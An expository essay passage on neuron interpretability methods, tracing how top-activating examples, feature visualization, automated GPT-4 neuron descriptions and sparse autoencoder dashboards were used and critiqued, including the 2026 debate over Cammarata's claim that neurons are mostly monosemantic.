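For example, suppose a neuron is silent in 890 of 1,000 cases, activates at 50 in 100 cases and activates at 500 in the other ten. Curves make up 30 of the weak cases and all ten of the strong ones. The weak and strong cases each contribute 5,000 to the total activation, so curves contribute 1,500 + 5,000 = 6,500 of 10,000, or 65%. They account for only 40 of the 110 firings, or 36%.

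For 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves together made up 55%. The researchers chose this measure because it roughly reflects how much each level of activation affects the rest of the network. They considered it conservative, since some operations in the network pass on only the highest value in a region. They attributed the remaining 45% to labelling errors and noisy images that caused the neuron to misfire. Their explanation may be right, but it was an interpretation, and only one person had labelled the images.

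The labelled images were less useful for measuring sensitivity, which is how often the neuron fires when a curve is present. Strong activations are so rare that, after correction, most of the images labelled as curves were ones where the neuron fired weakly or not at all. A few labelling mistakes among the huge number of images with weak or no activation would greatly distort the result, so the researchers did not report a figure.

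The researchers tested this side of the claim with drawings instead. Simple drawn curves produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. The neuron responded to curves over a wide range of radii and largely ignored colour and brightness. Angles activated it when one of their lines matched its orientation, and the activation rose as the researchers rounded the corner into an arc. Barely visible changes to a drawn curve could also move the activation by several standard deviations, a weakness that no photograph had shown.

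All this took months, although the researchers had expected a week. They said afterwards that they had understood the basics of curve detectors at first glance, and that feature visualization and dataset examples together were strong evidence of what a neuron does. The experiments support this for curve detectors, but the researchers had picked those neurons partly because curves are easy to draw and test.

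In another of their cases, 4a:406, dataset examples corrected a mistaken impression. It looked like a detector for upward-facing curves, but it also responded to curves at two other angles. The photographs showed the tops of cups and pans seen from an angle, so a tilted circle explained all three responses. The researchers had found one shape behind what looked like several, which Cammarata later said they had failed to do with 4e:55.

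### Neuron 4e:55 and the V shape

In 2020, Olah and colleagues used feature visualization to rule out a shared property that would explain why cat faces, car fronts and cat legs all activate neuron 4e:55. They saw such neurons as a serious problem for their project. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, a single weight stands for 25 possible connections, and a researcher cannot consider them one at a time.

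On 15 October 2026, Cammarata rejected this reading in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he called an informal working hypothesis. He had by then left OpenAI for Goodfire, a startup that studies how AI models work internally. He wrote that the early examples of polysemantic neurons had convinced much of the field, himself included, that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Researchers had then turned to sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts. If he is right, they chose the units that today's browsers show partly because they had misread a few pictures.

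On his blog thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata's account of how he changed his mind. Cammarata opened the grid of cat and car images he had seen hundreds of times and, for the first time, spent a few seconds asking what single thing they might have in common. Almost at once, he saw a V shape. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* describes the shape as the pointed face of a cat and the front of a car seen at an angle. Cammarata told *MIT Technology Review* that spotting it took about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model.

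Cammarata supported the new reading with other images. According to Head Topics, pool-table corners and a bullet train's nose also activate the neuron, and round shapes inhibit it. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that V-shaped flames and fox faces activate it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron does not fire for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Cammarata also found more than a hundred other neurons in InceptionV1 that, in his view, each detect one pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects.

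A revision on 30 October narrowed the claim. According to Head Topics, Cammarata clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that they have the V shape in common.

### Was the new reading tested better than the old one?

The V-shape reading predicts a response to a pool table, which the 2020 reading gave no reason to expect. It also predicts which inputs should not activate the neuron, and the dobermann and the snail's shell fit that prediction. This makes it easier to prove wrong than a list of things the neuron has responded to.

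But the press accounts describe individual examples, not a measurement like the 55% for 3b:379. Many photographs contain a corner or a point, so a person looking for V shapes in images that activate a neuron will often find one. To rule this out, someone would have to label images from the whole range of activations without seeing the activations. The labels would show how much of the neuron's total activation comes from V shapes and how often it fails to activate when there is a clear V. A full account would also have to explain the cat legs.

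Drawings could help separate the two readings, as they did for curves. If a plain V on a white background strongly activates 4e:55, the shape alone is enough. If the neuron activates strongly only when fur or shiny metal is also present, "V shape" leaves out much of what it detects, and the 2020 description was more accurate than the October headlines suggested. Given the revision, a result somewhere in between seems likely.

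The top examples could not settle whether the neuron responded to a shared feature or to unrelated ones, because they fit both readings. Cammarata saw the V without new data, but an experienced team had already looked at the old grid and ruled out any shared feature. Feature visualization did not prevent the mistake either. It produced separate images of cats and cars, which the researchers took as evidence that the two were unrelated, but a shared outline can also appear in separate images.

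Cammarata also withdrew the group's main example of superposition, based on the network's connections. In 2019, he and Chris Olah had found a car feature that seemed to spread into several dog neurons in the next layer. They interpreted this as the network storing the car feature among unrelated neurons for later neurons to recover. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination. How later neurons use a feature was also one of the seven arguments for curve detectors. He wrote that the car circuit was the only one of its kind he had ever seen, and that he knew of no second published example.

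He blames the unreadable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer on flaws in the network's design, made worse by weak tools. When he trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with newer design features, he found 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. He put the new model online, where readers can browse it and check his judgement neuron by neuron, much as they could with Microscope.

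### Estimates for language models

Cammarata made a similar argument about language models. In 2023, he worked on an OpenAI project that had a language model write and score descriptions of the 307,200 neurons in the company's GPT-2 XL. Even by the project's most generous measure, only about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable. Hindustan Times reports that, working with modern AI tools, he now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from the same model have one main meaning.

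A sample of 500 gives a margin of error of about four percentage points, so chance cannot explain the difference. But the two projects applied different standards. A neuron can have one main meaning even if nobody has written a description that predicts its activations well. The increase therefore reflects both better tools and a different question, and we can't tell from the two figures how much each contributed. thezvi makes the same objection to comparing the 1.7% with Cammarata's higher estimate for a newer model.

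That estimate is for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Cammarata treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". In preliminary audits, he judged that about 90% of poles had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2 to 4% were not yet understood. He wrote that he nearly left the figure out, but early reviewers wanted a rough number.

The result depends on how many of the weaker activations a researcher includes. One of his examples, a neuron for the *Titanic*, also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines. When he considered only strong activations in small samples he had studied closely, the share that were not arbitrary mixtures rose to about 97%. He argued against using one threshold for every neuron because he thinks researchers should respect the range each neuron has learned. Judging each neuron by its own range may be appropriate, but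 it makes the percentage difficult for others to reproduce.

It also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". He calls this process, in which a neuron comes to detect related things during training, recursive generalization. He counts them all as part of one job, but somebody looking only at the finished neuron might count two.

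In some of his examples, the tool hid or failed to decode text that was needed to interpret the neuron. The tool that described the *Titanic* neuron used only earlier text, so it listed unrelated functions in places where the neuron was often detecting that "boat" came next. Another neuron, in an example quoted by thezvi, fired mostly on "pr" but also on encoded web addresses and some Bengali. When he decoded the addresses, he found that they contained "pr" words. A reader of the top examples could easily have mistaken this neuron for a polysemantic one, and a browser that decoded and translated the text would have prevented the mistake.

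IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but thought it defined a single meaning too loosely, and that several of the examples still looked polysemantic to him. This is partly a disagreement about words, but if "one main job" covers a whole chain of loose associations, knowing the job may not help a researcher predict when the neuron will fire.

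Nanda's other objection would apply even if the 90% were correct. He told reporters that researchers might understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee a complete picture. Hindustan Times illustrates this with a neuron for pointed objects that becomes part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with a neuron for socks. Though the example is fanciful, even an accurate page about one unit does not show what units do in combination. Head Topics also reports that he thinks a full understanding requires explaining how neurons connect.

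According to *Media Monitor* (2026), Chris Potts of Stanford University said the essay was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because knowing that a neuron has a main job is a small part of knowing what the network computes with it.

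### Testing the descriptions

On 10 November, Goodfire published a more technical study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. They had AI agents run experiments on neurons and write descriptions, then tested the descriptions in several ways.

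A judge model given only a description of the neuron could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random passages rarely resemble the description. Using passages on closely related topics would make it harder.

The simulation test is more demanding. Switching off a neuron worsens the model's predictions. The researchers replaced the neuron's strong activations with values that a model had guessed from the description, which repaired 73% of the damage that such a replacement could repair. They also used the descriptions to write new text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a ten-billion-token corpus. Like feature visualization for curve detectors, this shows that the described content causes the neuron to fire.

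Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier components drove each neuron and which later ones used its output, and grouped the results into what they call modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. But the researchers accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, meaning they have more than one meaning, and their appendix describes a neuron for Colorado with a rare second mode for tornadoes.

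One of their results supports looking at strong activations first. When they kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the experts and set the rest to zero, the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, rose by 2.9%. They found that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activations or below the 3rd.

A list of top examples covers far less than the top 3% of activations. In a dashboard built from 3.1 million tokens, the top 3% is about 93,000 tokens, and a list of 20 examples shows peaks at only 20 of them. A second mode could be common within the top 3% and still be missing from the list.

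The sparsity result also came from one model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) ran a similar test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In the Qwen model that Goodfire had tested, the share was about 18% when inneratom-ai counted an always-on expert that Tigges and colleagues had left untouched. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure directly.

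### What a neuron adds to the output

Most of this dispute concerns what makes a neuron fire. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Anthropic researchers Shone and Dunlap (2026) instead studied what each neuron contributes to a language model's output. When an MLP neuron fires, it adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to a running total that all the layers share. The researchers used a tool called the J-lens to interpret these vectors as words, then tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers.

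They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of sampled cases. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the word "John" when a prompt is about either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. The two kinds of prompt seem to have almost nothing in common until a reader sees the output. The neuron's automated description, produced with Choi and colleagues' method, does not mention John. The neuron adds the word through its negative activations, which a list of the highest values would leave out.

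It is still debatable whether this makes it a neuron with one meaning, since the apostle and the software share only a name. The 1% is a share of sampled cases, not of neurons, so it doesn't confirm Cammarata's 90%. But the method supplies evidence that top examples cannot, which the Circuits researchers asked for in 2020 under the heading of use.

In the follow-up, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) still used top examples, combining top-activating passages with automated descriptions and J-lens readings to choose neurons for safety tasks. The chosen neurons mostly detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity searches did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. These results support combining the three sources, but they don't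 show how well the top passages would have worked alone.

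## Why did top examples become the first view for neurons in language models?

Microscope showed optimized images and top examples for a neuron. When researchers turned to language models, they kept the top examples but had no reliable way to make the text equivalent of an optimized image. By 2023 they were using lists of top passages to rate neurons, publishing them on websites and giving them to other language models as input.

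### Optimizing a sentence

A program can make a pixel slightly redder and check whether a neuron's activation rises, but it cannot make the word "green" slightly more like the word "red", because there is no word in between. Language models convert each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a program could adjust those numbers gradually. However, the result would usually not match any token, so a person could not read it as text.

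Bäuerle and Wexler, in *What does BERT dream of?*, tried to get around this for BERT, a language model that Google published in 2018. At each position they gave the model a weighted mixture of tokens, with weights

w = softmax(z / t)

where z contains one adjustable score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. The temperature t controls how evenly the weights are spread. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while a temperature of 0.25 gives 0.98, 0.02 and almost nothing. The program adjusts the scores to raise the neuron's activation and slowly lowers the temperature, so that each mixture settles on a single token.

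The optimized sentences quickly turned into gibberish. In one successful run the activation rose from 0.0436 to 0.0570, but other runs ended lower than they started. Changing only one word worked more often, but not always. For one neuron, Bäuerle and Wexler tried every word in the vocabulary and found that "hands" gave the highest activation. The optimization had ruled out "hands" while it was still mixing tokens, leaving only three word fragments that barely activated the neuron. Another neuron responded strongly to "for" but not to the words with the most similar embeddings, and a method that moves in small steps has trouble finding a word like that.

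The baseline was a search through a large corpus for the sentences that activated a neuron most, and every optimization run started from one of the top ten. Optimization wasn't limited to sentences in the corpus, so it should have easily found inputs that activated the neuron more strongly, but it often failed to.

This was one method on one model, and Bäuerle and Wexler noted that earlier researchers had more success with simpler models. Artificial text is also a more realistic option now, as shown by the passages that Tigges and colleagues composed from neuron descriptions. The lack of an alternative helps explain why people chose top examples around 2022, but it is a weaker reason to use them today.

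### What people found in the top 25

Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, used top examples to study what MLP layers store. They wrote the layer as

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the input at one token and f is an activation function such as ReLU. Each neuron has one row of K, its key, and one row of V, its value. The key determines which inputs make the neuron fire, and the value is what the neuron then adds to the layer's output.

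Their model had 16 layers of 4,096 neurons and was trained on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer and computed their activations on every prefix of every training sentence, where a prefix is the sentence up to some word. For each of the 160 neurons, a graduate student in language processing read the 25 prefixes with the highest activations and described any pattern that appeared in at least three. The student also labeled each pattern as shallow, such as a repeated word, or semantic, such as a shared topic.

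The students found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted some pattern. Shallow patterns dominated the first nine layers. For instance, the top prefixes of one neuron in the first layer all ended in "substitutes". The top prefixes of a neuron in the last layer were about television shows but shared no wording.

A pattern had to appear in only three of a neuron's 25 top prefixes to count. Geva and colleagues argued that a pattern would be unlikely to recur three times in sentences drawn at random. That is reasonable, but random directions would have been a harder comparison. Szegedy and colleagues had shown that random directions in an image model also have coherent top examples, and Geva and colleagues did not give the students any. Only one student read each list, so we don't know how often two readers would have agreed. Patterns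 could also overlap. For example, one neuron's prefixes were about the military and also ended in "base" or "bases". The average of 3.6 patterns therefore does not mean that a typical neuron had three or four meanings.

The lists of top examples covered very little of what the neurons did. Geva and colleagues found that a typical input activated 10% to 50% of the neurons in a layer. The average neuron must therefore fire on at least a tenth of all prefixes, or around ten million in a corpus of about 100 million words.

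Two of their other tests did not depend on anyone's reading of the lists. In the first, they deleted single tokens from the top 50 prefixes of 1,600 neurons. Deleting the last token had more effect than deleting the first, but less so in the upper layers, which fits the students' judgement that the lower layers respond to particular words. In the second, they compared the token that each neuron's value promoted most with the word that came next in its top example. In the upper layers the two matched for up to 3.5% of neurons, against 0.0004% by chance. That is strong evidence that what activates these neurons is connected to what they predict, but for the great majority the top example did not show which token the neuron promoted most.

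### Interpretable at first glance

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, used people's reactions to top examples as a measurement. They worked at Anthropic and wanted to know whether a different activation function would make neurons easier to interpret. Their function was

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

applied to all the neurons in a layer together, with each neuron's input multiplied by its own softmax weight. Large values suppress smaller ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A single large value survives almost unchanged, while four equal values of 1 shrink to a quarter each. They hoped this would push the network to give a concept its own neuron instead of spreading it over many.

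To test this, team members spent one to two minutes per neuron looking at about 20 snippets, each a few paragraphs long, with the neuron's activations highlighted in shades of red. They marked a neuron as interpretable if a single rule or category explained at least 80% of its strongest firings. At each of five model sizes, they rated 60 neurons from a SoLU model and 60 from an ordinary model, without knowing which model a neuron came from.

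| Model size | Ordinary model | SoLU model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | about 35% | about 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The gap at 64 layers is about five neurons in a sample of 60, so it could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggested that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated ideas, which a reader is less likely to recognize in two minutes.

The stated reason for using such a quick test was the number of neurons. The Circuits researchers had needed two papers to establish what a handful of curve detectors did, and nobody could study hundreds of neurons that closely. At one to two minutes per neuron, the quick test takes 10 to 20 hours for 600 neurons.

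The evaluation measured whether a person could quickly come up with a rule from a neuron's strongest activations. The rule may be wrong, and it may not cover the weaker activations. Evaluators saw text that fit the rule but didn't activate the neuron only when it happened to be in the same snippet, so a neuron that fires on only some phrases about music could pass as a music neuron. The result also depended on the evaluator. One of the three rated only about 20% of the ordinary models' neurons as interpretable, while the other two rated about 40% as interpretable, apparently because the first was less willing to ignore small activations.

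The evaluators were blinded, so the comparison between the two kinds of model is more trustworthy than either percentage. But Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in the comparison too. They wrote in a note added after publication that they had hoped a neuron with one meaning at strong activations would usually have one meaning overall, but that further experiments had made them doubt this, especially for models designed to have clean strong activations.

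SoLU alone made the models perform like ones 30% to 50% smaller, so the researchers added LayerNorm, which rescales the layer's output to a standard size. If a concept is spread thinly over many neurons, SoLU shrinks it and LayerNorm enlarges it again. The network can then keep its strong activations easy to interpret while it carries other information in weak ones, which top examples don't show. Anyone who chose between designs by rating their neurons' top examples might therefore end up with a model that only looks easier to understand.

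In one-layer models, researchers could check their interpretation of a neuron against its weights, because each neuron directly affects the prediction of the next token. One neuron seemed to fire on base64, a way of encoding data as strings of mixed-case letters and digits. Its output weights raised the probability of mixed-case fragments and lowered that of common English words, as researchers would expect if this interpretation were right.

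### Neuroscope

Neel Nanda had worked on the SoLU study while at Anthropic. In 2022 he created Neuroscope, a website with a page for every neuron in a range of language models. Each page shows the 20 texts that activate the neuron most, with the tokens coloured by activation.

*DeepDecipher* (Garde, Kran and Barez, 2023) reports that the site covers 25 models, including four versions of GPT-2, three Pythia models and a set of small models that use either SoLU or the more common GELU. Nanda ran each model on texts of 1,024 tokens from the kind of data it was trained on: nine billion tokens of OpenWebText, two billion of the Pile, or 1.7 billion of web text and Python code. For a model run on OpenWebText, the texts on a neuron's page are the top 20 of about 8.8 million.

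Nanda thought that feature visualization depended on images being continuous, and that it did not seem to work for text. He considered top examples useful but somewhat unreliable. He took a consistent pattern in them as fairly good evidence that a neuron responds strongly to that pattern, but not that it responds only to that pattern. He made the same point about the SoLU ratings.

He warned that readers easily describe a neuron too broadly, such as saying it detects cutlery when it detects forks. They can also describe it too narrowly, such as saying it detects romance novels when it detects fiction, if most of the fiction in the dataset is romance. One of his examples is a neuron that fires on "the" after "love", in what look like comments on arts and crafts blogs. A reader can't tell from the list alone whether the blog context affects the neuron or whether people just often write "love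 the" on those blogs.

Nanda therefore advised people to use the pages to form guesses and then test them on new text. He suggested writing some passages that should activate the neuron and others that should not, then deleting words or swapping in synonyms. Deleting whole words can still miss details. For example, a neuron for the Eiffel Tower receives the name as four tokens, "E", "iff", "el" and "Tower", and might ignore "el", which deleting the whole word would not reveal. He also pointed out that these models process text from left to right, so the text shown after a highlighted token cannot have contributed to its activation.

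For testing, Nanda provided a tutorial on building an interactive version, in which a user loads a model and types in text. That took some programming, whereas anybody could open a page of top examples. His advice to do both was sound, but the site made looking at top examples much easier than testing.

### GPT-4 as the reader

In May 2023, OpenAI had a language model read the lists of top examples. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) credits Nick Cammarata with the idea of having GPT-4 explain neurons. He and William Saunders also built most of the project's neuron viewer. Cammarata and Gabriel Goh, another member of the team, had both used top examples to study CLIP's neurons, so they brought to this project a method they had already used for images.

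Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, describe the procedure for GPT-2 XL:

1. Run GPT-2 XL on 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens and record every neuron's activations.
2. For each neuron, select the five excerpts that contain its highest activations.
3. Give GPT-4 these excerpts as a list of tokens, each with its activation, and ask for a short description of what the neuron does.
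4. Give GPT-4 the description and some new excerpts without their activations, and have it predict the activation at each token.
5. Compare the predictions with the real activations.

In the fourth step, called simulation, Choi and colleagues explain that the simulator assigns a probability to each whole number from 0 to 10, and the prediction is the average of those numbers weighted by their probabilities. If it gives 70% to 0, 20% to 5 and 10% to 10, the prediction is 2.

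The score is the correlation between the predicted activations s and the real activations a:

r = Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(aᵢ − ā) / √( Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² · Σ (aᵢ − ā)² )

where s̄ and ā are averages and the sums run over all tokens. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real values, and 0 means that they are no help.

The score depends heavily on which excerpts go into the fifth step. Bills and colleagues scored descriptions both on a mixture of top and random excerpts and on random excerpts alone. The imaginary unit from earlier had top examples that were all about dogs, so GPT-4 describes it as "dogs", and the simulator predicts 8 for every snippet about dogs. For simplicity, each snippet has one activation.

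| | Snippets | Real activation | Predicted activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, unit fires | 500 | 8 | 8 |
| Dogs, unit silent | 4,500 | 0 | 8 |
| Other topics, unit fires | 49,500 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Other topics, unit silent | 945,500 | 0 | 0 |

The description will probably score 1 on a sample of five top snippets and five random ones, because the unit probably won't activate on any of the random ones. Over the full million snippets, it scores only 0.26. The mixed sample doesn't show that the unit fails to activate on some dog snippets and activates on other topics.

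Top excerpts are useful in a test because five random snippets would contain no activation about 77% of the time, and a correlation is undefined when one of its two quantities never changes. Random excerpts give a fairer picture of a neuron's behaviour, but a test needs many of them. In *Automated Interpretability*, notes for a university class, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) observe that OpenAI's scores were generally low but looked more encouraging with top excerpts mixed in.

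OpenAI reported that more than 1,000 neurons, about 0.3% of the total, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. It interpreted such a score to mean that, according to GPT-4, the description accounted for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior", which does not include its weaker activations. OpenAI also said that most of these high-scoring neurons were not very interesting, that the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, and that people still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4.

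Lee and colleagues tried to improve the descriptions by changing how the excerpts were presented to GPT-4 and the weaker GPT-3.5. Their best format dropped the numbers and gave the plain text followed by a list of the tokens with high activations. This cut the prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. On randomly chosen neurons, it raised GPT-3.5's average score from 0.10 to 0.12 but made no significant difference for GPT-4, which scored about 0.12 either way. Every version of the prompt still included only top excerpts.

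They also had five members of their team rate how well descriptions matched the activations shown in OpenAI's viewer, using neurons that OpenAI had scored above 0.35. GPT-4's descriptions received about 4.4 out of 5. But in the simulation test, GPT-4's descriptions of neurons chosen by the same rule scored only about 0.23 on average. The simulator, a version of GPT-3.5, may explain part of the gap. The two tests also measure different things, since a description can match the activations on display but predict activations on new text poorly.

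Besides the top excerpts, OpenAI released random samples from several ranges of activation and a fully random sample for every neuron, as well as links to connected neurons, according to *Automated interpretability*, Ecosyste.ms' listing of the project's code. A browser built from this data could therefore have shown something other than the top examples first. The listing also records an error that OpenAI found in August 2023. The team had run the models with a slightly different version of GELU from the original, which made the published activations slightly wrong, with a median difference of 0.009 for GPT-2 Small.

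People read the top examples, and GPT-4 now also used them to write a description of the neuron. Because the description was based on the strongest activations, a visitor to the viewer who sees that it matches them learns little about the rest of the neuron's behaviour.

### Neuronpedia and Transluce

Other tools soon built on this data. DeepDecipher, by Garde and colleagues, put Neuroscope's texts and OpenAI's descriptions on one site, along with diagrams from a method called Neuron to Graph, which replaces tokens in strongly activating passages to find which ones matter. Garde and colleagues acknowledged that all three sources depend on top examples, which may not represent a neuron's usual behaviour, and that they had not had time to test how usable the site was.

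Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 as a reference site for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) recalls that he used OpenAI's data and code along with data from Neuroscope, and that William Saunders advised him informally. He soon turned the site into a game in which players used a neuron's strongest activations as clues, then voted for an existing explanation of the neuron or wrote their own.

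Players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, and half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. This suggests that GPT-4's explanations left out things people could see in the same lists. The comparison favored the players, though, because they could read the existing explanation first and had little reason to write a new one unless they thought they could improve on it.

Lin noticed that the scoring was also flawed. If a neuron's top examples were "blue cat", "white cat" and "black cat", the right answer would be a cat with a colour before it, but "the word 'cat'" often scored higher. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, later explained that simulation scoring favours broad descriptions. A simulator can predict a high activation on "stop" in every context and still get a high correlation, even if the neuron fires on the word only in some contexts. Lin closed the game in early 2024 and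 turned Neuronpedia into a platform for researchers, mainly those studying sparse autoencoders.

Later that year Choi and colleagues at Transluce, a research organization, published descriptions of every MLP neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They followed OpenAI's approach but changed how the descriptions were written and chosen. For each neuron, an explainer model read 10 to 20 top excerpts, with strong activations marked by brackets instead of numbers, and wrote 25 candidate descriptions. A small model trained for simulation then scored the candidates, and the highest-scoring one went into the database. This cost about $0.046 per neuron, or roughly $21,000 for the whole model.

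One neuron in the last layer shows why the researchers wrote so many candidate descriptions. Its top excerpts included a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a passage in Russian, a software bug report and some Italian text about black holes. A description of the neuron as responding to mentions of stability and reliability scored 0.08, while one that listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. Both were based on the neuron's top excerpts, and it took predictions on new text to show which was better.

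The descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for descriptions that people wrote for a subset of the neurons. The test used each neuron's top 20 excerpts from text that the explainer had not seen, plus five random excerpts to penalize descriptions that were too broad. Because four-fifths of the excerpts activated the neuron very strongly, the 0.61 is much weaker evidence of how well the descriptions predict a neuron's behaviour on ordinary text.

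## What do browsers for sparse autoencoder features keep and add?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on a language model produces thousands or millions of unnamed features. Browsers for these features keep the list of top examples from neuron browsers and add other views, including examples that activate a feature more weakly and lists of the words that the feature makes the model more likely to produce.

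### The parts of a dashboard

Neuronpedia has a page for a feature near the start of GPT-2 Small that seems to respond to the word "curve". The page is a typical SAE dashboard, and its main parts give different information about the feature.

| Part | Question it answers | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Automated explanation | What is a short name for this feature? | A language model, usually given the top examples |
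| Top examples | What activates it most strongly? | The highest-ranked passages in a dataset |
| Examples from lower intervals | What activates it moderately or weakly? | A random sample at each level of activation |
| Histogram and activation density | How strongly and how often does it fire? | Every token in the dataset |
| Promoted and suppressed tokens | Which next tokens does it make more or less likely? | The model's weights |
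| Similar features | Do other features do nearly the same thing? | The directions in the SAE |
| Live text testing | Does it fire on text of my choice? | A new run of the model |

According to *SAE Features*, Neuronpedia's guide to these pages, the explanation appears at the top left. In the text of the "curve" page, the token lists and the density come next, followed by the examples. For many features, Neuronpedia had GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 write the explanation from the top examples, so a visitor reads a summary of those examples before the examples themselves.

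The token lists don't depend on a dataset. A feature is a direction d, and its activation estimates how far the model's running total has moved along d. Let U be the matrix that converts the running total into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Then

w = d · U

gives each token's weight, and the dashboard lists the tokens with the highest and lowest weights. For the "curve" feature, the highest are "curves" (1.18), "curve" (1.13) and "balls" (1.11). The last one makes sense if the model expects "curveballs", but "atism" (0.89) has no obvious connection to curves. Ten of GPT-2 Small's 12 layers come after this feature, and the calculation ignores whatever they do with it.

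To find similar features, Neuronpedia compares their directions, d₁ and d₂, by cosine similarity, d₁ · d₂ / (‖d₁‖ ‖d₂‖), which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. This can show that an SAE has divided a concept among several features, which the top examples for any one of them would not show. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found one San Francisco feature in an SAE with about a million features, two in one with 4 million, and eleven in one with 34 million.

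Live testing lets a reader check a guess about what a feature represents on text that isn't in the dataset. Templeton and colleagues did this with a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that fired on a misspelled variable, "rihgt", in a Python program. It also fired on similar bugs in two other programming languages but not on typos in English prose, so it was neither specific to Python nor a general typo detector. It even fired on a division by zero, which involves no typo. They concluded that it represents many kinds of errors in code. Neuronpedia offers this kind of test for every SAE feature, and its developers added it because top-activating examples can mislead.

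### Anthropic's first viewer and the lower intervals

Most later dashboards were modeled on the viewer that Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They trained SAEs on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons and focused on an SAE with 4,096 features. The viewer drew its examples from 100 million tokens of text. It used only ten tokens from each text, which limited how many of a feature's examples could come from the same text, and showed each token with four others on either side.

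Anthropic's earlier study of SoLU models had judged neurons mainly by their top examples. Bricken and colleagues considered this a weakness because many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning until one examines their weaker activations. They therefore divided the range from zero to each unit's maximum into 11 equal intervals and sampled examples from each. If the maximum is 11, each interval is 1 wide, and a viewer that samples this way is as likely to show an activation near 3 as one near 10, however rare the stronger activation is.

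They also used the intervals to compare features with neurons. One team member scored 412 intervals from 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. He formed an interpretation from the whole range, then rated his confidence in it, how specific it was, and how well it fitted the activations and the promoted tokens. The median score out of 14 was 12 for feature intervals and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis. Higher intervals fitted the interpretations better than lower ones.

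The exact scores deserve little weight because they come from only one annotator, who was also an author, but a gap this large is hard to attribute to his taste. It is less clear whether the gap exists in other models. In 2026, Cammarata, Goodfire and Anthropic's own researchers reported that neurons in much larger models are easier to interpret than this result would suggest.

A feature for Arabic script shows what the lower intervals add. Bricken and colleagues could check every activation of this feature, rather than a sample, because Arabic script can be recognized automatically. Arabic made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. That share was 98% above an activation of 5 and 25% where the feature was barely active. A list of top examples would have reflected only the 98%. Most of the feature's total activation still came from Arabic text, so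 "Arabic script" is a good label, and the top examples would have led a reader to it.

The top examples of neurons were much less helpful in this case. The researchers searched the top 20 examples of all 512 neurons for Arabic and found only one passage, listed under a neuron whose other examples were mostly English. The neuron whose activity best matched the feature's responded to a mixture of languages, of which Arabic was a small part.

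The viewer also showed the effect of switching a feature off. It underlined tokens in one colour if the model then predicted them less well and in another if it predicted them better. Without the Arabic feature, the model became worse at predicting Arabic text, which is evidence that the model uses the feature.

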